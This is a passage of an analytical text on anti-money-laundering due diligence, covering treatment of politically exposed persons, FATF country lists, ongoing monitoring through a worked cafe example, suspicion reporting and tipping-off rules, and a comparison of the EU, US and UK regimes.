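Parliament had already ordered a review of how firms treated domestic PEPs, in an Act that became law on the day of Farage's announcement. For *The treatment of Politically Exposed Persons* (2024), the FCA wrote to more than 1,000 UK PEPs and received 65 responses. It also collected data from 36 firms, examined the policies of 15 of them, and read 40 customer files at five of those 15. Thirty of the files concerned UK PEPs or people connected to them.

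Seven of the 15 firms used definitions that were too wide. One included senior executives of an international sports organisation, another included board members of government-funded charities, and a third counted political party candidates and union representatives as close associates. One had a category of "distant family members" that included cousins and in-laws. Five firms lacked suitable procedures for removing PEP status after someone left office, and two of these would never consider removing it from a former head of state or government. In one file, a customer who had been inactive in his role for four years was still classified as a PEP.

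The FCA found less support for the complaints about intrusive questions. Most of the files contained no excessive requests, but one firm repeatedly contacted a long-standing customer, and then his employer, when it already knew enough about his wealth and salary. The FCA also found that some checks were too light. One firm relied on its internal systems to establish the source of wealth and funds of two high-risk customers, and another had inadequate evidence of these in four of its eight files.

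All 15 firms said they would not refuse a UK PEP merely for being one. Between July 2022 and June 2023, they turned away or dropped UK PEPs or their relatives and associates in about 120 cases, roughly two thirds of them at one firm. The cases involving PEPs equalled about 0.7% of the firms' 8,234 UK PEP customers, and those involving relatives and associates equalled about 0.6% of the 10,989 customers in that group.

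The firms attributed these decisions to concerns about financial crime, but this included cases where customers had not supplied the requested information. If an MP's sister gives up on a questionnaire she received only because of her brother's job, the firm will record a failure to provide information. A few firms outside the group of 15 were also accepting no PEPs while they fixed their controls. Therefore, more people were probably refused or lost an account because of PEP status than the firms' answers suggest, though the review cannot show how many.

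The FCA concluded that its 2017 guidance was still broadly appropriate, so the 2025 version made only minor changes. The main ones gave firms more flexibility over who approves a PEP relationship and added the lower-risk starting point from the 2024 law. The definition of a PEP stayed much the same. The FCA says that in Britain it should normally cover members of parliament and the devolved legislatures, ministers, Supreme Court judges, and civil servants and military officers at or near the top. It excludes local councillors, and the FCA clarified that it also excludes non-executive board members of government departments. Firms should stop treating a PEP's relatives as connected persons as soon as the PEP leaves office. In lower-risk cases, a firm can take information on wealth from public sources and its own records, and a less senior manager can approve the relationship.

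The 2017 guidance advised firms to treat UK PEPs as generally lower risk, but members of parliament still complained. Firms had little reason to take that advice when a supervisor might later fault them for doing too little. The 2024 law protects them better because it requires lighter measures for domestic PEPs without other risk factors, which had previously been only the regulator's preference. By the time of the review, ten of the 15 firms had changed their procedures in response.

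### Is a status rule justified?

The best reason to set the level of due diligence by office is that some offices give access to public money and to decisions that others will pay to influence. A minister who awards a mining licence can earn more from one bribe than in a lifetime of salary. The same power can make a bank reluctant to question him, particularly if his government regulates the bank or borrows from it. A junior employee will find it easier to ask a minister about his villa if the law requires the question, because she can present it as routine rather than as an accusation.

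A fixed rule, such as a published list of offices, also makes it harder for a bank's senior managers to decide who is a PEP based on their political preferences or business interests. FATF warns that this may happen without national guidance on which posts count.

However, the rule applies to many people, and, as with non-resident customers, few of them are likely to be guilty. At the 15 British firms, it covered 19,223 customers, with about four relatives and associates for every three office-holders. The FATF stresses that the measures are preventive and imply no criminal conduct, and that refusing someone only for being a PEP is contrary to Recommendation 12. A judge's daughter may still be unable to get a mortgage, and the FCA notes that such experiences may discourage people from taking public roles.

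The rule also misses people such as hospital purchasing officers, who are usually too junior to be PEPs but may have far more opportunity to take bribes than an opposition member of parliament. Corrupt ministers can use such officials, or companies with hidden owners, to hold money for them. The Wolfsberg Group's *PEP Guidance* advises banks to keep their focus on "grand corruption", meaning corruption at a high level of government. Adding sports executives and PEPs' cousins to the list takes staff time away from those cases.

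On balance, the automatic rule is easiest to defend for foreign office-holders with power over public money, where the bank knows least and bribes can be largest. The case is much weaker for domestic legislators without executive power, and weaker still for their brothers and sisters. The British compromise keeps the measures compulsory but makes them lighter for domestic PEPs, which is reasonable where courts, auditors and the press are likely to expose corruption. Where corruption is less likely to be exposed, the same presumption would protect the corrupt officials the rule is meant to catch. Companies in other industries, including AI companies with state-linked customers, would also have to choose between applying a rule to everyone with a given status, which is easier, and judging each customer individually, which is more accurate.

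### Countries named by the FATF

Recommendation 19 requires banks to apply enhanced due diligence to relationships and transactions with people, companies and financial institutions from countries for which the FATF calls for it. The measures must be effective and proportionate to the risks. When the FATF asks, countries must also be able to impose countermeasures, such as refusing to let the named country's banks open branches or limiting business with that country.

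The FATF calls for enhanced measures only for countries on the black list, which makes enhanced due diligence mandatory in those cases. For countries on the grey list, which are under increased monitoring, it asks banks to consider the country's weaknesses when they assess risk. Comsure's *Jersey law confirms FATF grey-listed jurisdictions do not automatically trigger statutory EDD* describes grey-list status as one factor in a broader assessment, and reports that Jersey amended its law in April 2026 in line with this distinction.

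British law used to treat the two lists alike. Under the rules described in HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (February 2026), firms had to apply enhanced due diligence to every customer established in a country on either list. The lists then covered 25 countries, including Kenya, Vietnam, Monaco and Bulgaria. Individuals counted as established where they lived, so the requirement covered a customer living in Nairobi but not one born there who had settled in Leeds. Companies counted as established where they were incorporated or had their principal place of business. Firms could vary how thoroughly they carried out the required steps, but could not omit any of them.

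The Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing (Amendment) Regulations 2026 limited compulsory enhanced due diligence to customers from countries on the black list. This cut the number of countries covered from 25 to three: Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. The change took effect on 30 June, according to ICAEW's *Changes to the Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing Regulations 2026* (2026). HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026) says that the old rules had led to inconsistent or overly cautious interpretations, and that the change would help firms focus on higher-risk activity.

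A Kenyan flower exporter applying for a British account now gets a level of due diligence based on its own circumstances. If its ownership is clear and its payments match its invoices, standard due diligence may be enough. If it belongs to a minister's cousin and wants to receive money from a company with no known business, the bank must still apply enhanced measures. British financial sanctions, which require separate measures, are unaffected. In February, they applied to six of the 22 grey-list countries, including Syria and Venezuela.

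The change may affect customers less than the fall from 25 countries to three suggests. Stephenson Harwood, in *The Money Laundering Amendment Regulations 2026*, expects many firms, particularly large multinational ones, to continue some enhanced checks on customers connected to grey-list countries, in line with their group policies. The EU gives them a practical reason to do so, because it requires enhanced measures for business involving countries on its own high-risk list. Wirtz, in *List of high-risk countries and jurisdictions for money laundering and terrorism financing*, reports that the European Commission decided in December 2025 to add countries including Bolivia, which was on the FATF's grey list in February 2026. A bank with offices in London and Frankfurt may therefore find it simpler to apply enhanced checks to Bolivian companies at both, although only the Frankfurt office has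 to.

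## Monitoring when a customer's activity departs from the stated purpose

A bank can establish a customer's public office or country when she applies, but it cannot know how she will use the account. Ongoing due diligence, measure (d) of Recommendation 10, requires the bank to monitor that use.

The customer states a purpose when the relationship begins, and the bank turns it into an expected pattern of payments. Software or staff then compare actual payments with that pattern. A payment that doesn't fit raises an alert. An analyst investigates the alert and asks the customer for an explanation if the file doesn't provide one. The bank then keeps, raises or lowers the level of checks and updates the expected pattern for later comparisons.

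### A cafe with foreign transfers

Freya opens an account for her cafe and expects card takings of EUR 20,000 a month. Article 25 of the EU's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation lists what a firm must find out about purpose where necessary: the economic rationale, the estimated amounts, the source of the funds, their destination, and the customer's business or occupation. Freya tells the bank that her customers pay by card, a payment processor passes on the money, and she spends it on rent, wages, supplies and tax, all within the country. The bank can therefore expect about EUR 670 a day from one sender and nothing from abroad.

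The payments match this pattern for two years. In March, a foreign company sends three transfers of EUR 50,000 each, on top of the usual takings. Suppose the bank's software raises an alert when monthly receipts exceed twice the expected amount, or when a customer who declared no foreign business receives more than EUR 5,000 from abroad. The cafe sets off both alerts, because it has received EUR 170,000, or 8.5 times the expected amount, and EUR 150,000 of that came from abroad.

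Freya could send the money on within hours, so a bank that makes this comparison only at the end of the month may find the account empty. CMS's *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR* describes a June 2026 draft that lets firms check payments beforehand, in real time or afterwards, depending on their business. Lawyers and estate agents often can't see a client's payments, so the draft lets them rely on other evidence, such as documents, instructions and unusual behaviour that staff notice.

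Without contacting Freya, the analyst first looks up the foreign company, checks the company register for a change of owner, and searches the press. She also considers whether the transfers meet the Interpretive Note's test of "a material change in the way that the customer's account is operated" that does not fit the customer's business profile.

A change must meet both parts of this test. If the cafe is near a beach and takes EUR 35,000 in August, the change may be material, but it fits the business. The March transfers meet both parts because they differ from the usual receipts in size, origin and method of payment, and nothing in the file suggests that a cafe would receive them. An ordinary alert requires only an explanation, but a change of this kind casts doubt on the bank's data, so the bank must also recheck who owns and controls the cafe.

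The analyst then asks Freya what the money is for, unless the analyst already suspects laundering and asking might reveal that suspicion. The next step depends on Freya's answer and the evidence for it.

| Freya's explanation | Evidence | Level of checks | Expected pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| She inherited a flat abroad and sold it to a property company, which paid in three instalments | The will, and a sale contract with matching dates and amounts | Stays at standard | Unchanged, since the sale will not recur |
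| She has started to roast coffee for a foreign wholesaler | A supply contract, invoices and shipping documents | Standard for identity, enhanced for monitoring during the first year | Card takings plus regular payments from the wholesaler |
| A friend's business is using her account for a few months | None | Rises to enhanced, and the bank considers a suspicion report | None until the bank knows who the friend is |

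The analyst should check the quantities in the second explanation too. At EUR 15 a kilo, EUR 150,000 would buy ten tonnes of roasted coffee. A small machine behind the counter that roasts 15 kilos an hour would have to run for about 670 of the 744 hours in March to produce that much. Even if the invoices look perfect, they should ask where Freya roasts the coffee.

In the third case, even if Freya is telling the truth, she is acting on behalf of a friend the bank has never identified. The friend may be a beneficial owner of the money, so noting Freya's explanation in the file is not enough.

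Monitoring can also lower the level. If the bank had placed the cafe under enhanced monitoring because Freya expected to take a lot of cash, two years of modest card payments would be a good reason to move it to standard monitoring.

### Periodic and event-driven reviews

The bank keeps its customer information current through periodic reviews, done on a schedule, and event-driven reviews, prompted by a change or a new fact.

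The FATF sets no interval for periodic reviews. Article 26 of the EU regulation allows at most one year between updates for higher-risk customers who receive enhanced due diligence, and at most five years for all others. These limits will apply from July 2027, and within them the interval must depend on risk. A bank that reviews its customers every one, two or three years, as many did in the FSA's British sample, would comply. Asking a pensioner to confirm her address only every ten years would break the five-year limit, even if she qualifies for simplified due diligence.

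The limits apply to customer information and do not permit a bank to ignore payments between reviews. If transfers of EUR 150,000 a month began just after a review of Freya's file, up to EUR 9 million could arrive before a five-year review and up to EUR 1.8 million before an annual one. The same article therefore requires the bank to monitor the customer's activity throughout the relationship, across every product the customer uses, and to take account of the customer's dealings with other companies in the same group. Freya could not avoid monitoring by moving the transfers to a sister bank.

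The regulation also requires a firm to review a customer's information when their relevant circumstances change or when the firm learns a relevant fact about them. The firm must also do so in any year when the law requires it to contact the customer about beneficial ownership or under the EU's rules on tax cooperation. The June draft gives more specific examples, including changes in ownership or legal status, unusual transactions, negative news coverage, new PEP status, and changes in the customer's finances or business.

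An event-driven review can start within days, but only if the bank notices the event. Suppose Freya sells the cafe without telling the bank, and the buyer keeps the same staff, suppliers and card processor. The payments look the same, so software that examines only payments won't raise an alert. A periodic review at least gives the bank a fixed date to check the register and ask who owns the business. The new owner may lie, but investigators can use his false statement later.

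The draft also tries to limit unnecessary work. Firms can adjust the intensity of a review for a low-risk customer with no new activity since the last review. They also need not collect a new copy of every identity document that expires. Instead, they should consider the customer's risk, the issuing country's risk and whether a new document would add anything relevant. This is sensible because Freya's identity doesn't change when her passport expires, and checking whether she still runs the cafe is more useful to the bank than getting a new copy.

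### Vague purposes and stale files

A stated purpose as vague as "business income" would have covered Freya's foreign transfers as well as her card takings. An AI company that accepts "research" as a customer's intended use has the same problem.

A customer can also overstate the expected amounts. If Freya had forecast EUR 200,000 a month, the March transfers would not have exceeded the forecast, let alone twice that amount. The bank should check at the start whether the forecast is plausible, and later treat receipts far below it as a departure too. A cafe that forecast EUR 200,000 a month and takes EUR 20,000 may just be doing badly, but its forecast is no longer a useful basis for monitoring.

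Some software compares customers with their own recent past instead of their stated purpose. This is convenient because the baseline updates automatically, but a patient launderer can exploit it. Suppose he buys the cafe and increases its receipts by 5% a month. Each month's receipts are then only about 10% above the average of the previous three, which is unlikely to raise an alert. After *n* months the receipts are EUR 20,000 × 1.05ⁿ, or about EUR 116,000 after three years. Also comparing receipts with the original EUR 20,000 would show that they had doubled in the fifteenth month.

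The original figure also becomes misleading if nobody updates it. A cafe that opens two more branches may legitimately take EUR 60,000 a month and set off an alert each time. After closing ten such alerts, an analyst will probably close the eleventh without reading it, even if it concerns a foreign transfer. Updating the expected figure after the first good explanation would prevent this.

### False alerts

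Most alerts concern customers who have done nothing wrong. *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018) reports a survey of banks by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade body for large American banks. The surveyed banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that tracked follow-up inquiries from law enforcement, a median of 4% of reports led to one.

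These figures probably understate how many alerts were useful. Several alerts can lead to a single report, and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank that filed it. An alert can also be useful without leading to a report, as when Freya's new wholesale business turns out to be genuine and the bank updates her file. The institute's members also pay for the monitoring and would benefit from lighter rules. But the workload is clearly a problem, since at ten minutes each, 16 million alerts would take about 2.7 million hours, roughly a year's work for 1,500 people.

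With higher thresholds, the bank would have less work but miss more laundering. It could instead use more information in each comparison. An alert on every foreign transfer above EUR 5,000 would cover thousands of importers, whereas an alert on such transfers to customers who declared only domestic card takings would cover far fewer. The narrower alert again depends on a specific statement of purpose.

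Banks can also let software close alerts, but CMS reports that the June draft allows this only where automated analysis finds no sign of suspicious or unusual activity and no other material risk indicator. Firms must be able to explain to the authorities how their tools work, and owning an advanced system does not prove that the monitoring is effective. When a firm materially changes its method, it should document and validate the transition. These safeguards are necessary because a faulty rule that leads an analyst to misjudge one cafe may lead software to close every similar alert. A bank would be wise to have staff review a random sample of the alerts its software closes.

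### Continuous review and fixed cycles

*The End of the Onboarding Snapshot* (Díaz Santos, 2026) argues that due diligence is becoming continuous on both sides of the Atlantic, and that what matters now is the day something about the customer changes. Díaz Santos works for ThetaRay, which sells monitoring software and would benefit if banks agreed. The argument is partly right about the EU, but continuous review there supplements the fixed cycle rather than replacing it.

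The technical standards that AMLA finalised in September 2026 add checks between periodic reviews. According to Díaz Santos, firms must recheck PEP status "without delay" when a customer's information changes, and screen for sanctions regularly and whenever the lists or the customer's data change. AMLA's *Consultation on the draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring of a business relationship* (2026) also says that firms must "continuously monitor and review" their relationships. But the one-year and five-year limits are in the regulation, which neither technical standards nor guidelines can repeal, and the June draft kept periodic reviews alongside event-driven ones. *AMLA wants firms to notice when ownership changes* (Abbott Pugh, 2026) reports that AMLA published the final guidelines on 2 December 2026.

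FinCEN told American banks in 2020 that they had no categorical duty to update customer information on a fixed schedule. But they had to collect beneficial-owner information again each time a company opened another account, until a relief order ended this requirement in February 2026. DLA Piper (2026) explains that a bank may now limit these checks to when the company opens its first account, when the bank knows facts that would reasonably call the earlier information into question, and when its own risk-based procedures require a check.

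On 17 November 2026 FinCEN proposed to make this relief permanent. The FDIC, which supervises many American banks, welcomed the greater flexibility the same day (FDIC, 2026). WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) notes that the proposal covers only the identification and verification of beneficial owners, and that comments are due by 19 January 2027. The proposal therefore would not change the monitoring of payments. A separate proposal from April, in FinCEN (2026), would include ongoing due diligence, where it applies, among the core policies and controls of a firm's anti-money-laundering programme.

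WilmerHale sees little value in asking the same customer for the same information at every new account, which is right if the owners have not changed. But suppose Freya's cafe were in Ohio and she sold the company before it opened a second account. Under the old rule, the bank would have had to ask about ownership again, and the buyer would have had to disclose the sale or lie. Under the proposal, the bank can rely on its old information unless it has learned of the sale or its own procedures require a new check. Honest companies would have one less form to fill out, but the bank would depend more on noticing the sale by other means.

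## Refusal, exit and suspicion reports when checks cannot be completed

A bank that asks about an unexpected transfer or a hidden shareholder may never get a satisfactory answer. Under Recommendation 10, a bank that cannot complete the four standard measures, adjusted for risk, must not open the account or carry out the transaction. If the customer already has an account, the bank must end the relationship. In either case, it must also consider making a suspicious transaction report.

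### Considering a report and having to make one

The duty to consider a report is weaker than the duty in Recommendation 20, which requires a bank to report promptly if it suspects, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that money is the proceeds of crime or relates to terrorist financing. Because reasonable grounds are enough, a bank that ignores obvious signs cannot excuse itself by saying that nobody suspected anything. This duty applies to transactions of any amount, including attempted ones, so a bank must still report a suspicious applicant it has turned away.

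A bank must refuse an applicant whose identity it cannot verify, even if it reasonably decides that it has nothing to report. It must also report a customer it suspects, even if it has fully verified his identity and ownership, but Recommendation 10 does not oblige it to close his account.

The two duties often apply together. According to Comsure's *It's out* (2026), Jersey firms made 641 suspicion reports in the last quarter of 2025, and in 110 of them (17%) the firm had declined the business.

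A bank can reach the right outcome by asking three questions in order:

1. Does it suspect, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, laundering or terrorist financing? If so, it must report, whatever it decides about the account.
2. If it has no such suspicion, can it complete the checks with other evidence? If so, it can go ahead.
3. If it cannot complete them, it must refuse the customer or end the relationship, and consider a report.

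| Case | Example | What the bank does | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer will not answer | Boris refuses to hand over the holding company's shareholder register | Explains why it needs the register and sets a deadline, then refuses or closes the account | Must consider one |
| The customer cannot answer | A refugee's birth records burned with the registry | Looks for other reliable evidence or offers a limited account, and refuses only if neither is possible | Must consider one, but will usually have no grounds |
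| The answer creates suspicion | Freya says that a friend's business is using her account, but won't name the friend | Reports, then decides what to do about the account | Compulsory |

Boris's refusal is only weak evidence of crime, because he may dislike the questions, or another bank may have offered him an account with fewer of them. The grounds for a report are stronger if he refuses just after the bank asks about one particular shareholder. If the bank now suspects laundering, his case falls under the first question.

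The refugee's missing birth certificate makes the checks impossible only if no other evidence would suffice, so the outcome depends on how flexible the bank is. A bank that accepts only passports will turn away people the rule would let it serve. The rule also applies to customers individually, and the FATF says its standards do not envisage cutting off entire classes of customers.

### The ban on tipping off

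Recommendation 21 bans banks from telling customers about a suspicion report, because a launderer who learns of one can move money, destroy records or warn partners. In Britain, an employee who tips off a customer in a way likely to prejudice an investigation can go to prison for up to two years. In the United States, the law firm Pillsbury notes, existing rules generally prohibit sharing suspicious activity reports even with colleagues outside the country.

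The ban on tipping off customers conflicts with the duty to find out what is going on. Suppose Freya's bank stops its checks and only files a report, for fear of alerting her. If the money came from an inherited flat, one question would have cleared it up. The authorities now receive a report about an inheritance, and Freya may lose her account without learning why.

If banks explained every account closure except those that followed a suspicion report, any customer who got no explanation could guess that a report had been filed. A bank therefore has some reason to send the same vague letter to every customer whose account it closes, including those whose accounts were unprofitable.

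### Protection for reports made in good faith

A bank that reports a customer discloses confidential information, which could breach its contract with the customer. Recommendation 21 therefore requires countries to protect banks and their staff from civil and criminal liability if they report in good faith. The protection applies even if they didn't know exactly what the crime was, or if no crime took place.

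American law gives broad protection to banks that file suspicion reports, but courts have disagreed about whether the bank's suspicion must be in good faith. The federal appeals court that covers Florida held in 1997 that it must, while the one that covers New York held in 1999 that the statute contains no such requirement.

In Britain, Jayesh Shah and his wife sued HSBC's private bank for more than USD 300 million. The bank had delayed several of their payments in 2006 and 2007 while it waited for the authorities' consent, and had refused to explain the delay. In 2010 the Court of Appeal ruled that the bank had to prove at trial that it had suspected money laundering. The bank did so and won in 2012. In 2015 Parliament expressly protected those who report suspicions in good faith from civil liability.

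This protection is necessary because few employees would report a rich customer if he could sue them for being wrong. But it means a bank faces few consequences for a mistaken report, while the customer is delayed and often cannot find out why.

### American deadlines and the British defence

| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest amount that firms must report | USD 5,000 for banks, USD 2,000 for money transmitters | None |
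| Deadline | 30 days after the firm detects the facts, or 60 if it has no suspect | As soon as practicable |
| Can the firm ask for clearance to proceed? | No, it reports and decides for itself | Yes, it can request a defence |
| Reports in the latest year | 4.8 million (to September 2025) | 866,616 (to March 2025) |

American firms may also report smaller amounts voluntarily. When a matter needs immediate attention, such as suspected terrorist financing, they must telephone the authorities as well as file a report. After filing, a bank can keep the customer or close the account. Law enforcement may ask the bank in writing to keep an account open so that investigators can watch it, but the bank may decline.

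In Britain, dealing with criminal property is an offence, so a bank that suspects Freya's money comes from crime could commit an offence merely by closing her account and paying her the balance. To avoid this, it can send the National Crime Agency a report asking for a defence against money laundering. If the agency grants it, the bank can pay her without committing the main laundering offences. The defence does not certify that the money is clean, and the bank may still refuse to pay.

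If the agency does not respond within seven working days, the bank may proceed. If the agency refuses, the bank must wait out a 31-day moratorium while investigators decide whether to seek a court order over the money. Clifford Chance's *NCA annual report highlights* (2025) explains that a court can extend the moratorium 31 days at a time, up to 186 days. Throughout this time, staff may have to take calls from a customer who wants her money, and they cannot tell her about the request.

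Most customers wait far less, with decisions taking 2.8 days on average in 2024–25, according to *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026), a summary by CILEx Regulation, which regulates legal professionals. The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds* reports that the threshold below which certain firms need no defence rose from GBP 1,000 to GBP 3,000 in July 2025. Firms must still report suspicions about smaller sums.

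The system gives investigators a chance to stop money before it leaves. An American report filed after 30 days may come too late for that. AMLP Forum's *UKFIU publishes March 2025 SARs Reporter Booklet showcasing latest ML case studies* describes a business account with GBP 10 million in yearly transactions, including a GBP 50,000 transfer linked to fraud. The firm requested a defence so it could end the relationship. The authorities refused, and investigators found a larger fraud network. If the firm had paid out the balance and closed the account, that money would have been much harder to recover.

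### How the authorities use the reports

American suspicion reports rose from 4.3 million in the 2022 fiscal year to 4.8 million in 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). British reports fell slightly, from about 872,000 to 866,616. The two countries have similar rates, at roughly 14 reports per 1,000 people in the United States and 13 in Britain.

Nobody could study every American suspicion report in depth when it arrives. Spending ten minutes on each of 4.8 million reports would take 800,000 hours, or a year's work for about 440 people. Investigators instead search a database, usually for a name they already have. FinCEN counted 63.9 million searches of its reports in fiscal 2025. That count also covers searches of other types of report, including more than 21 million routine reports of large cash transactions.

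The tax authority's criminal investigators searched this data in 94% of their cases, but only 11.7% of the investigations they opened that year began with one of these filings. About nine in ten of those began with a suspicious activity report. When something else prompted an investigation, the reports could still help investigators find accounts or associates. These figures support a more modest claim than that of the investigators' chief, who called the data "often the first signal that something isn't right", as Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations* reports.

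The share of active FBI investigations linked to suspicion or cash reports ranged from 15% for terrorism to 48% for organised drug crime, though a link does not show that the report helped. Subjects from the five FBI programmes that FinCEN lists appeared in at most about 20,000 suspicious activity reports, or about 0.4% of the year's total. Other agencies use the data too, so the true share of useful reports must be higher, but nobody has published it.

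In 2024–25, British authorities stopped suspected criminals from getting GBP 382.6 million after firms requested a defence, up from GBP 240.1 million the year before. These requests made up only about one in fifteen suspicion reports. The UK government's *Economic Crime Plan 2 outcomes progress report* also linked suspicion reports to 36% of the value of assets denied to criminals in the year to March 2023. This share is better evidence than a count of searches because it concerns results, although other evidence may have led the police to the same assets.

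### Do firms report too much?

Critics argue that firms report to protect themselves rather than to inform the police. Suppose a report costs a bank USD 100 in staff time, and failing to file one that turns out to matter would bring a USD 1 million penalty. The bank then saves money on average by reporting whenever the chance of that penalty exceeds 1 in 10,000. The economist Előd Takáts argues in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) that if penalties for not reporting are too high, banks report so many harmless transactions that the authorities can no longer tell which ones the banks actually thought suspicious.

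The totals alone cannot show how much reporting is defensive. Inflation has roughly halved the real value of the American USD 5,000 threshold since it was set in 1996, so it now catches payments that are smaller in real terms. American banks must also report on cannabis businesses that are legal in their state, even when they see nothing unusual, because federal law still treats the businesses' income as criminal. Roughly 80% of these reports acknowledge such a customer without flagging suspicious activity, according to The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025).

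A high total can also hide professions that report too little. Paley, in *SAR struck*, calls British volumes "unwieldily high" but finds some sectors, including professionals who may enable crime, glaringly underrepresented. The National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes* support this. Fully licensed banks filed 508,817 reports through the agency's main reporting portal in 2024–25, while solicitors filed 2,189 and estate and letting agents 890. Some of this gap is natural because banks handle far more transactions. But about 59% of the solicitors' reports and 51% of the agents' asked for a defence, against 5% of the banks'. One likely explanation is that solicitors and agents tend to report when they need clearance for a deal, and much less often when they only have information to pass on.

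Defenders of high volumes reply that a report nobody reads today may matter in five years if its subject appears in another case. Investigators can also pool reports that mean little individually. FinCEN analysed 67,540 reports on suspected human smuggling from 2023 to 2025 and found that money services businesses had filed about 97% of them. In Britain, Plenitude Consulting's *UKFIU Publishes June 2026 SARs Reporter Booklet* (2026) summarises cases in which reports connected people, devices and accounts across separate investigations. These are successes the authorities chose to publicise, so they show that old reports can be useful, but not how often they are.

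The reply is strongest if the reports serve as a searchable archive, because irrelevant entries do little harm to someone looking for a particular name. It is weaker if they serve as warnings, because an urgent report can go unnoticed among thousands of routine ones. An archive also keeps the names of many innocent people, who cannot correct entries they don't know about. On this evidence, fewer automatic reports and better explanations of the serious ones would probably help more than another increase in the number of reports.

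American regulators may weaken banks' incentive to over-report. JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* describes an April 2026 proposal in which FinCEN accepts that firms cannot detect and report every illicit transaction. Once a bank has set up a proper programme, regulators would generally reserve major action for "significant or systemic failures". In July the Federal Reserve also proposed to emphasise systemic flaws over isolated ones, according to Campbell (2026), in *Fed proposal calls for higher threshold for BSA/AML citation*. Banks would then have less reason to fear missing a single report. But K2 Integrity, a consultancy, points out that the FinCEN proposal leaves the reporting requirements unchanged, and Haque (2026), in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform*, describes a debate in October over whether it would make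 supervision smarter or merely weaker.

### Notice and reasons when a British account closes

After the Farage affair, the British government promised customers more warning and clearer explanations when their accounts are closed. Its new rules apply to accounts opened on or after 28 April 2026 under contracts with no fixed end. A bank or other payment firm that wants to end such a contract must normally give at least 90 days' notice, up from two months. It must also explain its reasons in enough detail for the customer to understand them, and say how to complain, including to the Financial Ombudsman Service. Accounts opened before that date remain under the two-month rule.

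The exceptions cover most of the closures in this section. A bank does not have to give 90 days' notice if money laundering law requires it to end the relationship because it cannot complete due diligence, or if it reasonably believes that the account is being used for serious crime. It also does not have to give reasons if doing so would be unlawful, for instance because it would tip off the customer.

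A customer whom the bank drops for commercial reasons therefore gains the most. Boris could lose his account quickly, but if his bank has made no report, it can safely tell him that it closed the account because he withheld the shareholder register. If Freya's bank has reported her and believes that she is letting criminals use her account, she may get neither notice nor an explanation, even if the bank is wrong. She can still complain to the ombudsman, but without knowing what the bank suspects.

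## How the three levels became law in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom

The EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all committed to the FATF standard, but each has turned it into a different kind of law. From 10 July 2027, one detailed EU regulation will bind firms directly. American law requires each firm to run a reasonable anti-money-laundering programme and adds specific rules on a few points. British regulations set out all three levels of due diligence but leave much of the detail to guidance.

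| | European Union, from July 2027 | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main triggers | A business relationship, a large enough occasional transaction, helping to set up a company, suspicion, or doubt about the customer's data | A new account; separate identification rules for some cash transactions and transfers | A business relationship, a large enough occasional transaction, suspicion, or doubt about the customer's data |
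| Threshold for occasional transactions | EUR 10,000 in general; EUR 3,000 for cash; EUR 1,000 for transfers | No general threshold; identification for cash above USD 10,000 and many transfers from USD 3,000 | EUR 15,000 in general and EUR 1,000 for transfers, in the 2017 text |
| Share that makes someone a beneficial owner | 25% or more | 25% or more | More than 25% |
| Simplified checks | A list of permitted reductions where risk is low | No such level, but some customers are exempt from the ownership rule | The firm may adjust the extent, timing or type of its measures where risk is low |
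| Enhanced checks | Named cases, plus any other higher-risk customer | Named cases for some foreign customers; otherwise the firm's programme decides | Named cases, plus any other higher-risk customer |
| Who enforces | National supervisors; from 2028, AMLA for up to 40 large cross-border firms | FinCEN, the banking agencies and other federal regulators | The FCA, the tax authority, the Gambling Commission and professional bodies |

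The small difference in wording in the ownership row can change who counts as a beneficial owner. If four people each own exactly 25% of a company, all four are beneficial owners under the US rule and the new EU rule. A British bank would find no beneficial owner by shareholding and would have to look for someone who controls the company in another way.

### The EU's regulation

The EU passed its first anti-money-laundering directive in 1991 and has replaced or amended it several times since. A directive sets out what national laws must achieve, and each member state writes its own law to meet those aims. According to International Banker's *One Rulebook, One Supervisor* (2026), this left the 27 member states with fragmented rules and gaps in supervision that criminals could exploit. A launderer could open an account where the rules or the supervisor were weakest, then move the money freely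 around the EU.

Regulation (EU) 2024/1624 will replace most of those national rules. Its general threshold for occasional transactions is EUR 10,000, lower than the FATF's EUR 15,000, and for cash, firms must generally identify customers and verify their identity from EUR 3,000. Suppose a man changes EUR 7,000 at each of two branches of an exchange bureau and returns with EUR 6,000 the next day. Under the FATF threshold, the bureau need not identify him unless it notices that all three exchanges are linked. Under the EU rule, the bureau will have his name after the first exchange and can search for it at the second branch, although he could still try to avoid identification by sending friends with EUR 2,900 each.

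The regulation also settles how hard a bank must look for people who control a company without owning much of it, which the FATF's Interpretive Note leaves unclear. EU firms will have to check for control by other means alongside ownership, whatever the shareholder register shows. At the coffee company, the bank will have to look for someone like David, who owns 10% but can appoint and dismiss the directors, even after it has identified Anna, Boris and Clara.

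One of the enhanced cases covers customers with total assets of at least EUR 50 million, not counting their private residence, when a firm handles at least EUR 5 million of those assets through personalised services. Banks, other financial firms and businesses that set up or run companies and trusts must then get more information on the source of funds, take specific measures against the risks of those services, and manage conflicts of interest between the customer and the firm's staff. The last duty addresses the FSA's 2011 finding that relationship managers were too close to their clients to judge them.

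However, these duties apply only if the firm has already identified the relationship as higher risk, so a bank can avoid them by giving a rich client a low rating. A rule triggered by wealth alone would have been harder to avoid, but it would also have covered many people whose fortunes are easy to explain.

For low-risk customers, the regulation lets a firm review the customer's details less often, examine fewer transactions, collect less information about the purpose of the relationship, or delay verification by up to 60 days. This is stricter than the FATF's example of delayed verification, which sets no deadline. An account like India's, which a customer can keep for a year without full proof of identity, would probably be unlawful in the EU.

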